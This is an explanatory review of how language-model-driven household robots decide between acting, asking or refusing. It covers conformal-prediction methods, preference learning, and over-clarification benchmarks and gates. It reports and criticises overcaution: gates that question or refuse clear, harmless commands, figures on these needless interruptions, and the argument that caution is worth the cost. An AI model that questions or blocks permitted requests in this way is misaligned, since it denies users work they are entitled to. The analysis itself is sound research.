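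Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the command is to put the bowl in the microwave, and the model gives the metal bowl 0.48 and the plastic bowl 0.44. Both scores are above a cut-off of 0.18, so KnowNo would ask which bowl to use. LAP multiplies each score by a feasibility score. If those are 0.05 and 0.95, the products are 0.024 and 0.418, so only the plastic bowl is left and LAP uses it without asking. But LAP can't choose between two ordinary mugs, since both are listed and safe to pick up. Its first check can also eliminate the right answer if the object detector missed the object.

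Mullen and Manocha compared LAP with KnowNo on Ren and colleagues' commands, using GPT-4. On the simulated table, at a success rate of 60 percent, LAP asked for help with 8.9 percent of commands and KnowNo with 30.1 percent. In a real kitchen, at a success rate of 70 percent, LAP asked for help with 42 percent and KnowNo with 63 percent. The kitchen robot had no arm, so it drove to the object and a person put it in the robot's basket.

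These are large reductions, but at success rates few people would accept from a household robot. Mullen and Manocha also didn't calibrate a cut-off. They tried a wide range of cut-offs and compared the two methods wherever their success rates matched, so the results show that LAP's scores are better but not that LAP would meet a target success rate. Calibrating the new scores would restore the guarantee, because conformal prediction works with any score. The comparison also counts only sets with more than one option as requests for help, so cases where a high cut-off leaves no options don't add to the help rate.

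They also tried training GPT-3.5 on the simulated commands. This raised its help rate by an average of 14 percent, mostly because the model did worse on kinds of ambiguity missing from its training data.

### Introspective planning: reasoning from solved examples

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, have the model reason about a command before choosing an action. They first build a collection of examples. For each one, a person supplies the valid options and the model explains why they are valid. When a new command arrives, the system adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. The model then lists possible actions, explains which ones fit the command and are safe, and either names the valid options directly or supplies probabilities for conformal prediction.

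Liang and colleagues also point out that a robot can ask bad questions without this showing in its success and help rates. If someone asks for a soda and the prediction set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot is right to ask but shouldn't offer the apple. They therefore measured how often the set matched the valid options exactly, how often the robot asked about clear commands, and how often it was wrong when it didn't ask. The table gives their results, as percentages, with GPT-4 Turbo on kitchen commands that emphasize safety. The methods that use conformal prediction had a target of 85 percent.

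| Method | Success | Help rate | Clear commands questioned | Wrong when certain | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Model lists valid options, no solved examples retrieved | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 73.5 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 |

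KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but it asked for help on about half of the clear commands. When it was certain, it was wrong about a third of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover either rate, and a user would probably find such a robot annoying and unreliable.

Reasoning from solved examples improved both rates, but the model did best when it listed the valid options without conformal prediction. Liang and colleagues think part of the problem is that the conformal method treats options as mutually exclusive. If two mugs are equally valid, a model that must answer with one letter has to split its probability between them or favour one, while a model that writes a list can include both. Liang and colleagues also tried a version of conformal prediction that allows several correct answers, but it produced very large prediction sets.

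The direct method has no guarantee, and its solved examples were much like the test commands, so its 93 percent score might fall in a home whose objects and habits differ from those in the examples. Still, a model that recognizes the valid options nearly every time is more useful than a less accurate model with a guarantee.

### LofreeCP: working without token probabilities

KnowNo and LAP need the model's token probabilities. Su and colleagues designed LofreeCP in 2024 for models that return only text. It samples many answers and scores each one by how often it appears, how similar the answers are in meaning and how widely they vary. Labelled examples then determine the cut-off, as in KnowNo.

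The guarantee still applies, but the prediction set can't include an action that never appears among the samples. Ren and colleagues ran into this problem with their own sampling method. In some scenes, the model failed to choose the correct option in any of 20 attempts with different prompts, so asking more questions stopped improving the success rate. The sampling also took 20 times as long as KnowNo.

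### The comparison on AmbiK

Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP on AmbiK, their set of matched pairs. They set a target of 80 percent and used 100 commands for calibration, half of them ambiguous, and 800 for testing. The table shows what percentage of clear commands and of ambiguous preference commands each method asked about. A preference command leaves open a choice such as that between a glass mug and a ceramic one.

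| Model | KnowNo, clear | KnowNo, ambiguous | LAP, clear | LAP, ambiguous | LofreeCP, clear | LofreeCP, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 58 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52 | 50 | 8 | 8 | 75 | 77 |

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the robot typically asks about every command or about none. That is true of about half of these combinations. More generally, no method asked noticeably more often about ambiguous commands than about clear ones, and LofreeCP with GPT-3.5 asked more often about the clear ones.

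The prediction sets also rarely contained the right alternatives. Ivanova and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of options shared by the prediction set and the correct set by the total number of distinct options in the two sets. If the correct set is a glass mug and a ceramic mug, and the robot's set is the glass mug and a plate, they share one of three options, or 33 percent. Every method averaged below 20 percent, and most scores were at or near zero.

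The paper also measured how often the prediction set was larger for the ambiguous command in a pair than for the clear one. Its text says that only LofreeCP reached 10 percent, but its table shows KnowNo at 16 percent with GPT-4, 27 percent with GPT-3.5 and 40 percent with Llama 3 8B, and LAP at 40 percent with Llama 3 8B. The version in the conference proceedings contains both the sentence and the figures.

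Even 40 percent isn't impressive. Suppose half the sets contain one option, the rest are split evenly among two, three and four options, and set size is unrelated to ambiguity. The ambiguous command will still have the larger set in a third of pairs by chance.

### Why the methods did so badly

Conformal prediction should produce sets that contain a correct option about 80 percent of the time with any model, however poor. But with GPT-3.5, KnowNo's sets contained only 28 percent of the keywords that identify the intended action, even on clear commands. KnowNo should also have asked more questions with a weak model, as it did in Ren and colleagues' kitchen, but with GPT-3.5 it asked none. The mathematics is probably not at fault. These results suggest that the test broke one of the guarantee's assumptions or that the software had an error.

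Conformal prediction assumes that every command has a correct option. KnowNo ensures this by including a "not listed" option, but the prompt in the AmbiK tests offered only options A to D. If the model didn't include the right action among the four options it wrote, no cut-off could put that action in the prediction set.

The calibration labels may explain why the robot never asked. For preference commands, Ivanova and colleagues counted every plausible object as correct during calibration, such as either of two mugs, but in the test they looked for the one the user meant. Calibrating this way can lead a method to accept a confident guess as good enough. They list calibration values for KnowNo of 1.00 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.17 with Llama 3 8B. If these are the minimum probabilities for staying in the set, two options could never both pass with the GPT models, because their probabilities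 can't add up to more than 1.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile:

- If KnowNo never asked with GPT-4, none of its sets had more than one option, so it could not have had a larger set for the ambiguous command in 16 percent of pairs.
- A method that never asks for help found none of the intended keywords with any model. The Binary method, which gets its action from the same prompt, found 69 percent on clear commands with GPT-4.
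- With GPT-3.5, LAP found 2 percent of the keywords for clear commands in one table and 41 percent in another.

Finding out which of these figures are right would require a rerun, so the AmbiK results are weak evidence about how well conformal prediction can work.

Ivanova and colleagues also ran the methods on KnowNo's own 300 kitchen commands with GPT-3.5 Turbo. KnowNo asked for help with 80 percent of them according to the paper's text, or 85 percent according to a table, and succeeded on 79 percent. This is fairly close to Ren and colleagues' results with an older GPT-3.5, so the basic method seems to work as described on simple commands. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that AmbiK is harder. It probably is, but the changes to the options and labels could also account for much of the difference.

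LAP succeeded on only 17 percent of the same commands. Ivanova and colleagues say they can't compare this with Mullen and Manocha's results, which they believe came only from the simulated table. But Mullen and Manocha also tested LAP on the kitchen commands, where it reached 70 percent with GPT-4. The difference in models explains some of that gap, but a drop this large suggests that the two groups implemented LAP differently.

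The rerun supports a more modest criticism of KnowNo, that it asks about many commands that are already clear. The robot asked for help on 80 percent of the 300 commands, so even if it asked about all 170 ambiguous ones, it also asked about at least 70 of the 130 clear ones. Liang and colleagues found much the same with a better model, so AmbiK doesn't seem to be the cause of these needless questions.

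The model's probabilities are probably the main cause of those questions. KnowNo can set the cut-off correctly, but it can't make a model give a second mug more probability when the command is ambiguous than when it is clear. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the GPT models' lack of questions to overconfidence, which they link to preference training. LAP and introspective planning keep the guarantee but change what the model knows or considers before it assigns probabilities, and both reduced the number of questions.

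All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model might list the valid options more accurately, as GPT-4 Turbo did when given solved examples. But newer models may also be harder to calibrate. If a model returns only text, engineers have to sample it repeatedly and count how often it chooses each option, and Derner's tests suggest that the samples may hardly vary. If all ten samples choose the white mug, the blue mug has a frequency of zero, as do a plate and a spoon, so any cut-off based on frequency alone that keeps the blue mug in the set must also keep the plate and the spoon.

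## Personal preferences: acting on a default or asking

When someone asks a robot for a coffee, the right mug, strength and amount of milk depend on who is asking. The robot can't determine these preferences from general knowledge or with a better camera. It can either ask about all three before every coffee or act on a default.

### The argument for always asking

Ivanova and colleagues' argument that a robot should always ask about preferences draws on the philosopher Paul Grice. It has five steps:

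1. People talk to robots nearly as they talk to other people.
2. People who want a task done cooperate in conversation. According to Grice's maxims, they say as much as the listener needs, tell the truth, stay relevant and speak clearly.
3. If they leave something out, they therefore expect the listener to know it. Anyone who wants unwashed vegetables in their salad, for example, has to say so.
4. Preferences vary, and nobody can predict them.
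5. The robot should therefore always ask about preferences.

The third step works against the conclusion. If people say what the listener needs to know, someone who cares which mug the robot picks will mention it. Someone who doesn't mention it probably doesn't mind or thinks the robot already knows. The robot may still have reason to ask, since the person may not know that there are two clean mugs, but Grice's maxims alone suggest asking less about preferences.

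AmbiK's annotation guidelines describe preferences as the user's "unique and fickle desires". If preferences differ between people but stay stable, the robot has to ask each person only once. If they are also fickle, it has to ask every time. AmbiK can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out earlier sessions with the user, which Ivanova and colleagues say they did partly to keep the preference commands consistently ambiguous. Always asking is therefore a reasonable rule for a robot that is new to a home, but not for one that has worked there for months.

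People don't seem to follow such a rule with each other. Ivanova and colleagues cite earlier research in which clarifications made up about 4 percent of spontaneous conversations and 11 percent of interactions where one person follows another's instructions. These figures are only suggestive because they don't include how many instructions left a preference open.

### Plates, habits and honey

The rule fails most clearly for interchangeable objects, such as two plain white plates, because the person almost certainly has no preference between them.

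A robot also should not need to ask about strong habits. If someone has used the ceramic mug every morning for a month, the robot should already know that they prefer it. If the robot still asks, the person may reasonably wonder whether it has been keeping track of their choices.

Some choices are easy to undo. A shirt in the wrong drawer takes a few seconds to move. But one AmbiK command tells the robot to fill "the food storage container" with honey, in a kitchen that has a plastic container and a glass one. Switching containers is messy once the honey is in, so a robot that doesn't know which one the person wants should ask before it pours.

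### Comparing a default with a question

A simple rule covers all these cases. The robot should ask when the expected loss of its best default exceeds the cost of a question:

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong choice > cost of a question

Here p is the probability that the default is what the person wants. Suppose choosing the wrong mug has a penalty of 5 and asking a question has a penalty of 1. The robot should ask when 5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means when p is below 80 percent. If a wrong choice has a smaller penalty than a question, as with the plates, the robot should never ask. Derner's loss matrix extends this kind of comparison to infeasible and unsafe commands.

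The robot can estimate p by counting the user's past choices. It can add one imaginary choice for each mug so that a single morning doesn't put the estimate at 100 percent. If the user chose the ceramic mug 9 times in 10, the estimate is (9 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 83 percent, so the robot acts. If they chose it 8 times in 10, the estimate is 75 percent and the robot asks. For a new user who always takes the ceramic mug, the estimate would reach exactly 80 percent after three choices and 83 percent after four, so the questions would stop within a week.

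This estimate falls as the number of mugs grows. With a third mug that the user has never chosen, a mug chosen 9 times in 10 gets an estimate of 10 ÷ 13, or 77 percent, and the robot goes back to asking. With thirty mugs, the estimate is 25 percent. Adding much less than one choice per mug would reduce this effect.

The robot also has to be careful about what it counts as a choice. Suppose it brings the ceramic mug without asking and the user says nothing. If it records this as another choice of that mug, it will grow more certain every day that the user prefers it, even if the user only puts up with the mug to avoid correcting the robot.

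The rule undervalues early questions, because an answer today also improves tomorrow's default. Counting past choices is also the wrong method when a mistake could make someone ill. If serving the wrong milk carries a penalty of 100 for that reason, the robot should ask until it is 99 percent sure, which would take 98 identical choices in a row. It would do better to ask once about allergies and store the answer.

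### Learning rules from a few examples

Counting works for a choice that comes up every morning, but a robot tidying a bedroom will keep finding things it has never put away. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn a few examples into general rules. In one case, the user says that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. The model summarizes this as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, so it assigns a new beige shirt to the drawer.

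Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with two examples for every storage place. The table gives the percentage of new objects that the model assigned to the right place.

| What the model used | Right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense, no examples | 45.6 |
| Examples, no summary | 78.5 |
| Examples and its own summary | 91.2 |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5 |

These results support half of AmbiK's fourth step. Preferences differed so much between scenarios that common sense predicted them poorly, but two examples per place were usually enough to predict the rest. The researchers deliberately included many ways of sorting, so common sense might work better in an ordinary home. Examples might work less well there, because real people probably follow their own rules less consistently.

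On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85 percent of 240 objects correctly. The language model picked the right place for every object that the overhead camera located, so the errors came from finding, recognizing and handling objects. In a separate study, 40 people compared TidyBot's placements with those of a method that put each new object with the most similar example. They preferred TidyBot's in 47 percent of comparisons and the other method's in 19 percent. However, they were judging how well the placements fitted somebody else's examples, and people may be stricter about their own belongings.

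A summary can also generalize wrongly. The four clothing examples fit a second rule, that socks go in the drawer whatever their colour. Under the model's rule, black socks go in the closet, which is the wrong place for a person who keeps all their socks together. Wu and colleagues report other mistakes, such as a summary that merges the top and bottom drawers into "drawers". TidyBot has no step for asking a question, so a grey shirt goes wherever the model puts it.

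### Asking about the rule instead of the object

When several rules fit the examples, a robot can ask which one is right. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, did this for putting groceries in a fridge:

1. The user demonstrates twice how they arrange their groceries.
2. A language model writes five possible preferences that fit both demonstrations.
3. The system makes a plan for each preference. It then calculates how far each plan would fall short of the best available plan if each preference were the true one.
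4. If some plan's average shortfall is 0.07 or less, the robot uses that plan.
5. Otherwise, it asks the yes-or-no question that should narrow down the preferences most, updates their probabilities and checks again.

Suppose the five preferences are equally likely, and one plan satisfies three of them perfectly but falls short by 0.1 under the fourth and 0.5 under the fifth (these figures are invented). The average shortfall is 0.6 ÷ 5, or 0.12, which is above the 0.07 threshold, so the robot asks a question. If the answer rules out the fifth preference, the average falls to 0.1 ÷ 4, or 0.025, and the robot acts. It still doesn't know which of the four remaining preferences the person has, but the plan is good enough under all of them. This is close to the rule for the mugs, with the 0.07 threshold in place of the penalty for asking a question.

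In 100 test cases, Wang and colleagues' system identified the right preference 58 percent of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A method that asked no questions was right 35 percent of the time. Another method, which left the whole conversation to a language model, was right only 39 percent of the time. The model used up its questions by going through every possible preference for a category of food, and Wang and colleagues' system asked 72 percent fewer questions than it did.

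Even so, it was wrong in 42 percent of cases, although the simulated user was unusually helpful. A language model played the user and answered from a written statement of the true preference, whereas a real person may never have thought about where the yogurt should go. The method also assumes that one of the five preferences is correct. If none is, the robot can stop asking and act on a wrong one. In the hardest scenarios tested on a real fridge, the robot placed 89 percent of items according to the preference the system had inferred, which may not be the one the person holds.

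### Demonstrations that settle a vague command

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to interpret vague commands. In its example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If the user says only "Stay away", the robot can't tell what to avoid. So the user also shows it a path, and a language model compares this path with the shortest one. If the user's path bends around the laptop, the model rewrites the command as "Stay away from the laptop".

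In simulation, with six simple preferences, the model's rewritten commands included the right one 76.4 percent of the time. The model offered 1.12 versions on average, so it usually chose a single interpretation. A robot could catch some of the errors by reading the rewritten command back to the user.

The rewritten command also specifies which parts of the scene matter. The system uses this to train a network that scores possible paths, and it penalizes the network when its scores depend on anything else, such as the position of the table when only the laptop matters. In tests with clear commands, this approach needed up to 4.7 times less data than an earlier method to perform about as well. The tests on a real robot arm still used 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, far more than a family would provide.

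Demonstrating a preference by guiding the robot's arm around a laptop takes more effort than answering the question "Away from what?", so demonstrations make the most sense for preferences that are hard to put into words, such as how much room to leave.

### Remembering preferences

In *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (Murata, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), robots that had learned different parts of a home each had a table of how likely each object was to be in each room. GPT-4 used these tables to decide which robot should fetch what, and it was right in 47 of 50 cases. With common sense alone it was right in 26, slightly worse than random assignment, which was right in 28. The tables cover where things are, not what people want, but as with TidyBot, a little local information helped much more than general knowledge. In an earlier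 study of the same approach, the robots needed at most 10 rounds of learning in homes with ordinary layouts and 60 in homes with unusual ones.

Several systems from 2026 also store personal preferences. The robot in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) keeps them in text files, so when the user asks for afternoon tea, it can retrieve an old note that they prefer sugar-free drinks. *MEMORA* (2026) describes a planner for one person's kitchen that is instructed to look up preferences when they may affect the plan. Such a planner still has to recognize that "make a coffee" doesn't specify a mug before it has a reason to look up which one the user prefers.

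Memory seems to matter to users. In *M2HRI* (2026), robots with long-term memory recalled facts more accurately, and people felt more strongly that these robots knew their preferences. Without long-term memory, the conversations still made sense but were impersonal.

Changes of preference are harder. In *CarryOn* (2026), a user told a robot what they liked. After the researchers restarted the program, the user said only "Make me a sandwich", and the robot still had the preference. When the user revised their diet in another conversation, the robot followed the new preference in 20 of 24 subtasks. An error rate of one in six is tolerable for a change in taste but not for a new allergy.

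Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested software agents, not robots, in *Why Bother Me Again?*, but their results give more reason for caution. Four simulated users gave feedback over 99 sessions, during which their preferences about how the agent should deal with them changed. Agents with memory systems that searched for relevant notes did no better than agents with no memory. A system that kept its notes in files was more accurate, but it applied preferences where they didn't belong. A household robot with this fault might learn that someone likes strong coffee at breakfast and then serve it at ten in the evening. Models also had trouble overriding their default behavior even when given the correct preference.

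### Announcing the default

A robot can also announce its default and carry on unless the person objects. If it says "I'll use the ceramic mug," someone who is happy with that choice doesn't need to answer.

Extending the mug example shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose that listening to an announcement costs 0.2, that the person catches a wrong choice four times in five, and that correcting the robot costs 1, the same as answering a question. The expected cost of announcing is then:

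0.2 + (1 − p) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5)

If the default is 83 percent likely to be right, the penalty is 0.5 for announcing, 0.83 for acting silently and 1 for asking. With these numbers, announcing is the best option whenever the default is between about 56 and 94 percent likely to be right, so it replaces many of the questions and many of the silent choices.

The result depends on people catching the mistakes. Even the trained users in Stoyanchev and colleagues' study approved some wrong plans, and a person who is half listening while getting dressed will probably miss more. If the person is out of earshot, the announcement doesn't help and the 80 percent rule applies again. People may also stop listening if the robot announces every choice, so it should announce only those it might plausibly get wrong.

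The robot should announce its choice and pause long enough for the person to object before it takes a step that is hard to undo, such as pouring the coffee.

### Stale preferences and other people's preferences

A long record of the same choice makes a robot slow to notice when a user's preference changes. Suppose someone has ordered regular coffee 30 times in a row and then switches to decaf. The robot's estimate that the user wants regular coffee starts at 31 ÷ 32, or 97 percent, and the user would have to correct the robot seven times before the estimate fell below 80 percent and the robot asked again. If the robot counted only the last ten choices, two corrections would be enough.

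But a robot that forgets quickly also forgets habits that come back, such as what someone eats when they are ill. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) studies a robot that has to find objects in a home where the resident is sometimes sick, without being told when. The robot searched better when it could still use its past sightings. The paper also cites research in which a language model accumulated errors as it repeatedly rewrote its memory, while keeping the original records worked about as well as any method of summarizing them. For preferences, this suggests keeping a dated list of each person's choices and giving recent ones more weight, instead of storing only a sentence like "prefers regular coffee".

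The list must also record who made each choice. Suppose Anna has asked for 90 coffees and wanted the ceramic mug 81 times, while Ben has asked for 10 and wanted it once. If the robot pools their choices, its estimate for the ceramic mug is 83 ÷ 102, or 81 percent. It will stop asking either of them, and Ben will get the wrong mug nine times in ten. This is easy to miss in the average, because the robot is still right 82 percent of the time across both users.

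Separate records solve the problem only if the robot can tell who is speaking. When it can't, it should use a default only if that default suits everyone who might be asking. The robot also has to work out who the request is for. If Anna says "make Ben a coffee", a robot that goes only by her voice will use her preferences instead of Ben's.

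## Needless questions about clear commands

Over-clarification means asking about a command that is already clear in its context. For example, a robot may ask Anna which mug she wants although it knows which one she likes, even when her command names the mug. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents in smart homes, counts a question as a failure if the request was already clear, if the conversation contains the answer, or if the question is as broad as "What do you want to do?" *LHAW* (2026), which tests software agents, also penalizes agents that repeat a question or ask several that barely improve the result.

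### Why a test needs clear commands

A test with only ambiguous commands can't show whether a robot asks needless questions about clear ones, because a robot that asks about every command gets a perfect score. The table compares four hypothetical robots on 80 clear commands and 20 ambiguous ones.

| Robot | Ambiguous commands questioned | Clear commands questioned | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
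| Always asks | 20 (100%) | 80 (100%) | 20% | 33% |
| Cautious | 18 (90%) | 24 (30%) | 43% | 58% |
| Selective | 16 (80%) | 4 (5%) | 80% | 80% |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

The percentage of ambiguous commands that a robot asks about is its recall. Precision is the share of its questions that concern ambiguous commands. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

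Ranked by recall alone, the robot that always asks comes first and the selective robot comes third. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a similar effect in text-based agents. Methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in accuracy when the test also included fully specified instructions.

Park and colleagues tested CLARA on a real robot arm with GPT-3.5 and InstructGPT. GPT-3.5 asked more questions about both ambiguous and unambiguous commands, and it had the lower F1 (0.75 against 0.83). Answers to the models' questions raised the robot's success rate by 33 percentage points with GPT-3.5 and by 28 with InstructGPT, which appears to be a difference of one command out of 18. Ranking the models by this gain alone would put GPT-3.5 first, even though it asked more questions about unambiguous commands.

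Precision depends on how common ambiguous commands are. If only five commands in 100 were ambiguous, as might happen in a home, the selective robot would ask about four of them and about five clear ones, so its precision would be below 50 percent. In a test with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear commands, its precision would be 94 percent. The question rate on clear commands is 5 percent in both cases, which makes it easier to compare between tests. This rate should be calculated per command rather than per step, because a robot that asks a needless question at 5 percent of steps would interrupt about 23 percent of five-step commands.

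A stricter test pairs each ambiguous command with a clear one and gives a robot credit only when it asks about the first and acts on the second. Always asking and never asking then both score zero. Ivanova and colleagues score each AmbiK command individually and count a question as correct only for ambiguous preference commands, so a robot that never asked would be right on 1,580 of the 2,000 commands, or 79 percent. They avoid this problem by reporting results separately for each type of command.

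*PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, proposes a single score that penalizes every question:

utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right on 90 percent of steps and asks one question every five steps scores 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 0.75. One that never asks and is right on 75 percent of steps gets the same score. Equal scores may be fair when the robots are fetching mugs, but the formula doesn't account for how serious the mistakes are. If some of the second robot's errors involved a hot stove, the first robot would be much better.

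### Thresholds, missing context and prompts

Some needless questions come from a cautious threshold. CLARA's threshold classes about one in five clear commands as unclear, so a household that gives 30 clear commands a day would get about six needless questions or refusals.

Other needless questions arise because the planner lacks context that the person takes for granted. Someone who says "put the milk away" after breakfast means in the fridge, even though the kitchen also has three cupboards. To understand this without asking, the planner may need the earlier conversation, a record of the household's routines, or just the knowledge that only one of those places makes sense.

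People seem to rely on such context when they decide whether to ask. In dialogues where one person told another what to build, *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found no strong correlation between ambiguous wording and clarifying questions. People usually asked when they were unsure what the task required, for example when the instructions gave the colour and number of blocks but not their orientation. A robot that asked whenever the wording was ambiguous would therefore ask many questions that a person wouldn't.

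Prompts that urge a model to look for ambiguity can also make it question clear commands, which may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged ordinary phrases in Valentine and Wollowski's test. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone didn't work for question answering, because models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

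An engineer who adjusts a prompt for one model can't assume that another model will ask as few questions. Given the same prompt in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), Gemma 4 asked an average of two questions, Qwen 3.5 asked four and Mistral Small asked six. Fewer than 20 percent of Qwen's questions were purely about clarifying the person's goal. Many of the others may still have been useful, since they were about how a mismatched plan fitted that goal.

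Prompting a model to consider whether the goal is ambiguous causes fewer needless questions if the engineer sets the threshold afterwards. Removing this phrase from CLARA's prompt lowered its AUROC on the simulated table from 0.864 to 0.801, so the phrase helped CLARA separate clear commands from ambiguous ones. If the phrase also raises the scores of clear commands, a threshold based on those scores will rise too.

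### When ten identical votes lead to a question

A gate can also ask needless questions because its probabilities are too coarse for the rule that uses them. In a simplified version of Derner's gate, the language model labels each command ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the gate uses only those ten votes. With two of the six model set-ups Derner tested, this gate didn't carry out any clear commands on any test set.

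Ten votes for "clear" don't prove that a command is clear, so the gate adds a small count, v, to each of the four conditions. After a unanimous "clear" vote, the probabilities are:

p(clear) = (10 + v) ÷ (10 + 4v)

p(each other condition) = v ÷ (10 + 4v)

The gate then acts only if:

p(clear) > 5 × p(ambiguous) + 2 × p(infeasible) + 18 × p(unsafe)

The weights come from Derner's loss matrix. Each weight is how much greater the loss is for acting than for asking when the command is ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. A needless question about a clear command has a loss of 1.

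| v | p(clear) | Each other condition | Level p(clear) must exceed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.042 | 1.04 | Ask |
| 0.4 | 0.897 | 0.034 | 0.862 | Act |

The gate asks about every command with a unanimous "clear" vote when v is above 5/12 (about 0.417), and acts on all of them when v is below it. Since 74 to 98 percent of the votes were unanimous, the value of v largely determined how the gate treated clear commands.

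Derner fitted v to labelled household commands. With reasoning off, v was 0.562 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.447 for Gemma 4. These were the only two set-ups that never acted on a clear command. With reasoning on, v was between 0.063 and 0.126 for both models and for GPT-6 Luna, the third model in the study.

The underlying problem is that v does not depend on the particular command. When v is 0.5, a unanimous vote gives "put the cup on the table" a 4 percent chance of being unsafe, the same as a command involving a knife. Multiplied by 18, that chance accounts for 0.75 of the 1.04 that p(clear) must exceed. Taking 20 votes instead of ten probably wouldn't help if they were still unanimous, because the changeover point would double but the fitted v probably would too.

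Asking was a defensible choice on the household commands, where almost a fifth of Gemma's unanimous "clear" votes did not match the labels. Derner estimates that asking after every unanimous "clear" vote was slightly better than acting there, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the opposite. Asking made no sense elsewhere. On the TRUST-NAV navigation commands, all 78 of Claude Haiku's unanimous "clear" votes and all 76 of Gemma's were correct, but the gate turned every one into a question.

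The average loss per command on TRUST-NAV was 0.490 for both Claude Haiku and Gemma. With the full CATWAY gate, the average loss was 0.126 for Claude Haiku and 0.091 for Gemma. Even a planner that had no gate, but had "ask" and "refuse" among its skills, had average losses of 0.278 and 0.182, respectively.

Which models failed depended partly on chance. The fitting procedure tried a fixed series of values for v, and the next value below Gemma's was 0.398, which would have cut Gemma's loss on TRUST-NAV to 0.106. GPT-6 Luna without reasoning was given that value and did not fail. When Derner refitted v on random resamples of the household commands, it was above the changeover point 51 percent of the time for Gemma, 41 percent for Luna and 97 percent for Claude Haiku. An engineer can run this check before installing the gate, without labelled commands from the new setting.

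CATWAY avoids the problem by also having the model rate each command's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1, so two commands with the same ten votes can get different probabilities. In the factory and delivery tests, CATWAY carried out 89 to 100 percent of the commands with unanimous "clear" votes, depending on the set-up.

CATWAY was still cautious in the home, where it carried out 72 percent of clear commands, compared with 92 percent for a plain prompt to choose between acting, asking and refusing. In a household that gives 30 clear commands a day, CATWAY would answer about eight of them with a question or a refusal.

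### What users tolerate

Users will differ on whether eight interruptions a day are too many. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) tested a robot that interrupted people with questions such as "What is your goal?" Participants found the robot helpful and only slightly distracting, but not very comfortable to interact with. The study varied the distance, timing and content of the questions but not how often the robot asked them, so it can't show how frequency affects people's opinion of a robot. Asking about someone's goal is also different from asking about a command they have just given.

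*VADER* (2024) describes a study of whether people consider a robot less capable if it asks for help. Participants felt significantly better able to help the robot when it asked. But the robot asked because it had run into trouble with a task, so participants could see why it was asking. They would see no such reason if a robot asked which mug to use when there was only one.

*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) cites research by Cakmak and Thomaz which found that some types of robot question burden people more than others, and that people prefer some types to others. Measures that only count questions treat "The blue one?", which takes a word to answer, the same as "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?", which makes the person reword the whole command.

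A more informative study would put robots that ask needless questions at different rates in people's homes for several weeks. Researchers could ask people how annoyed they were and record how often people ignored a question, answered without listening or switched the questions off.

### Asking fewer questions

Several recent methods are designed to ask only when the answer will be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent that uses software tools should ask only if it predicts that the answer will reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its next actions. A household robot following this rule would not ask which of several interchangeable plates to use.

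*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that are relevant to a programming task and that the user can answer. The model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. In the study, performance often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew. The study couldn't measure how tiresome the questions were because a language model simulated the user.

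*EgoAsk* (2026) describes a household robot that learns about people's belongings by asking about them. It estimates how valuable an answer would be and considers whether an earlier question is still unanswered, whether the user is teaching it something, and whether they have told it to pause. It checks its memory again just before asking. A robot could use the same checks for questions about commands. For example, it may not need to ask which mug Anna wants if she mentioned the ceramic one a few seconds earlier.

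A robot can also look for signs of over-clarification while it is in use. Derner suggests monitoring how often people confirm a command unchanged after the gate asks about it. If they usually do, the gate is probably too cautious. This requires no labelled commands, but he hasn't tested it, and a dangerous command may have been worth questioning even if the person confirmed it unchanged.

### Are needless questions a fair price for safety?

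One argument for cautious robots is that a question takes a few seconds, while an accident may injure somebody. Derner's loss values support this argument up to a limit. If a command must be either clear or unsafe, a question is justified once the chance that the command is unsafe exceeds 1 in 19, which allows up to 18 needless questions for every unsafe command. Ivanova and colleagues also consider obvious questions less objectionable when they concern safety.

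The argument works when there is a specific reason to suspect danger, such as a plate that may not be microwave-safe. But the vote-only gate asked about harmless commands because it added the same number to every command's score, and those questions did not make anyone safer.

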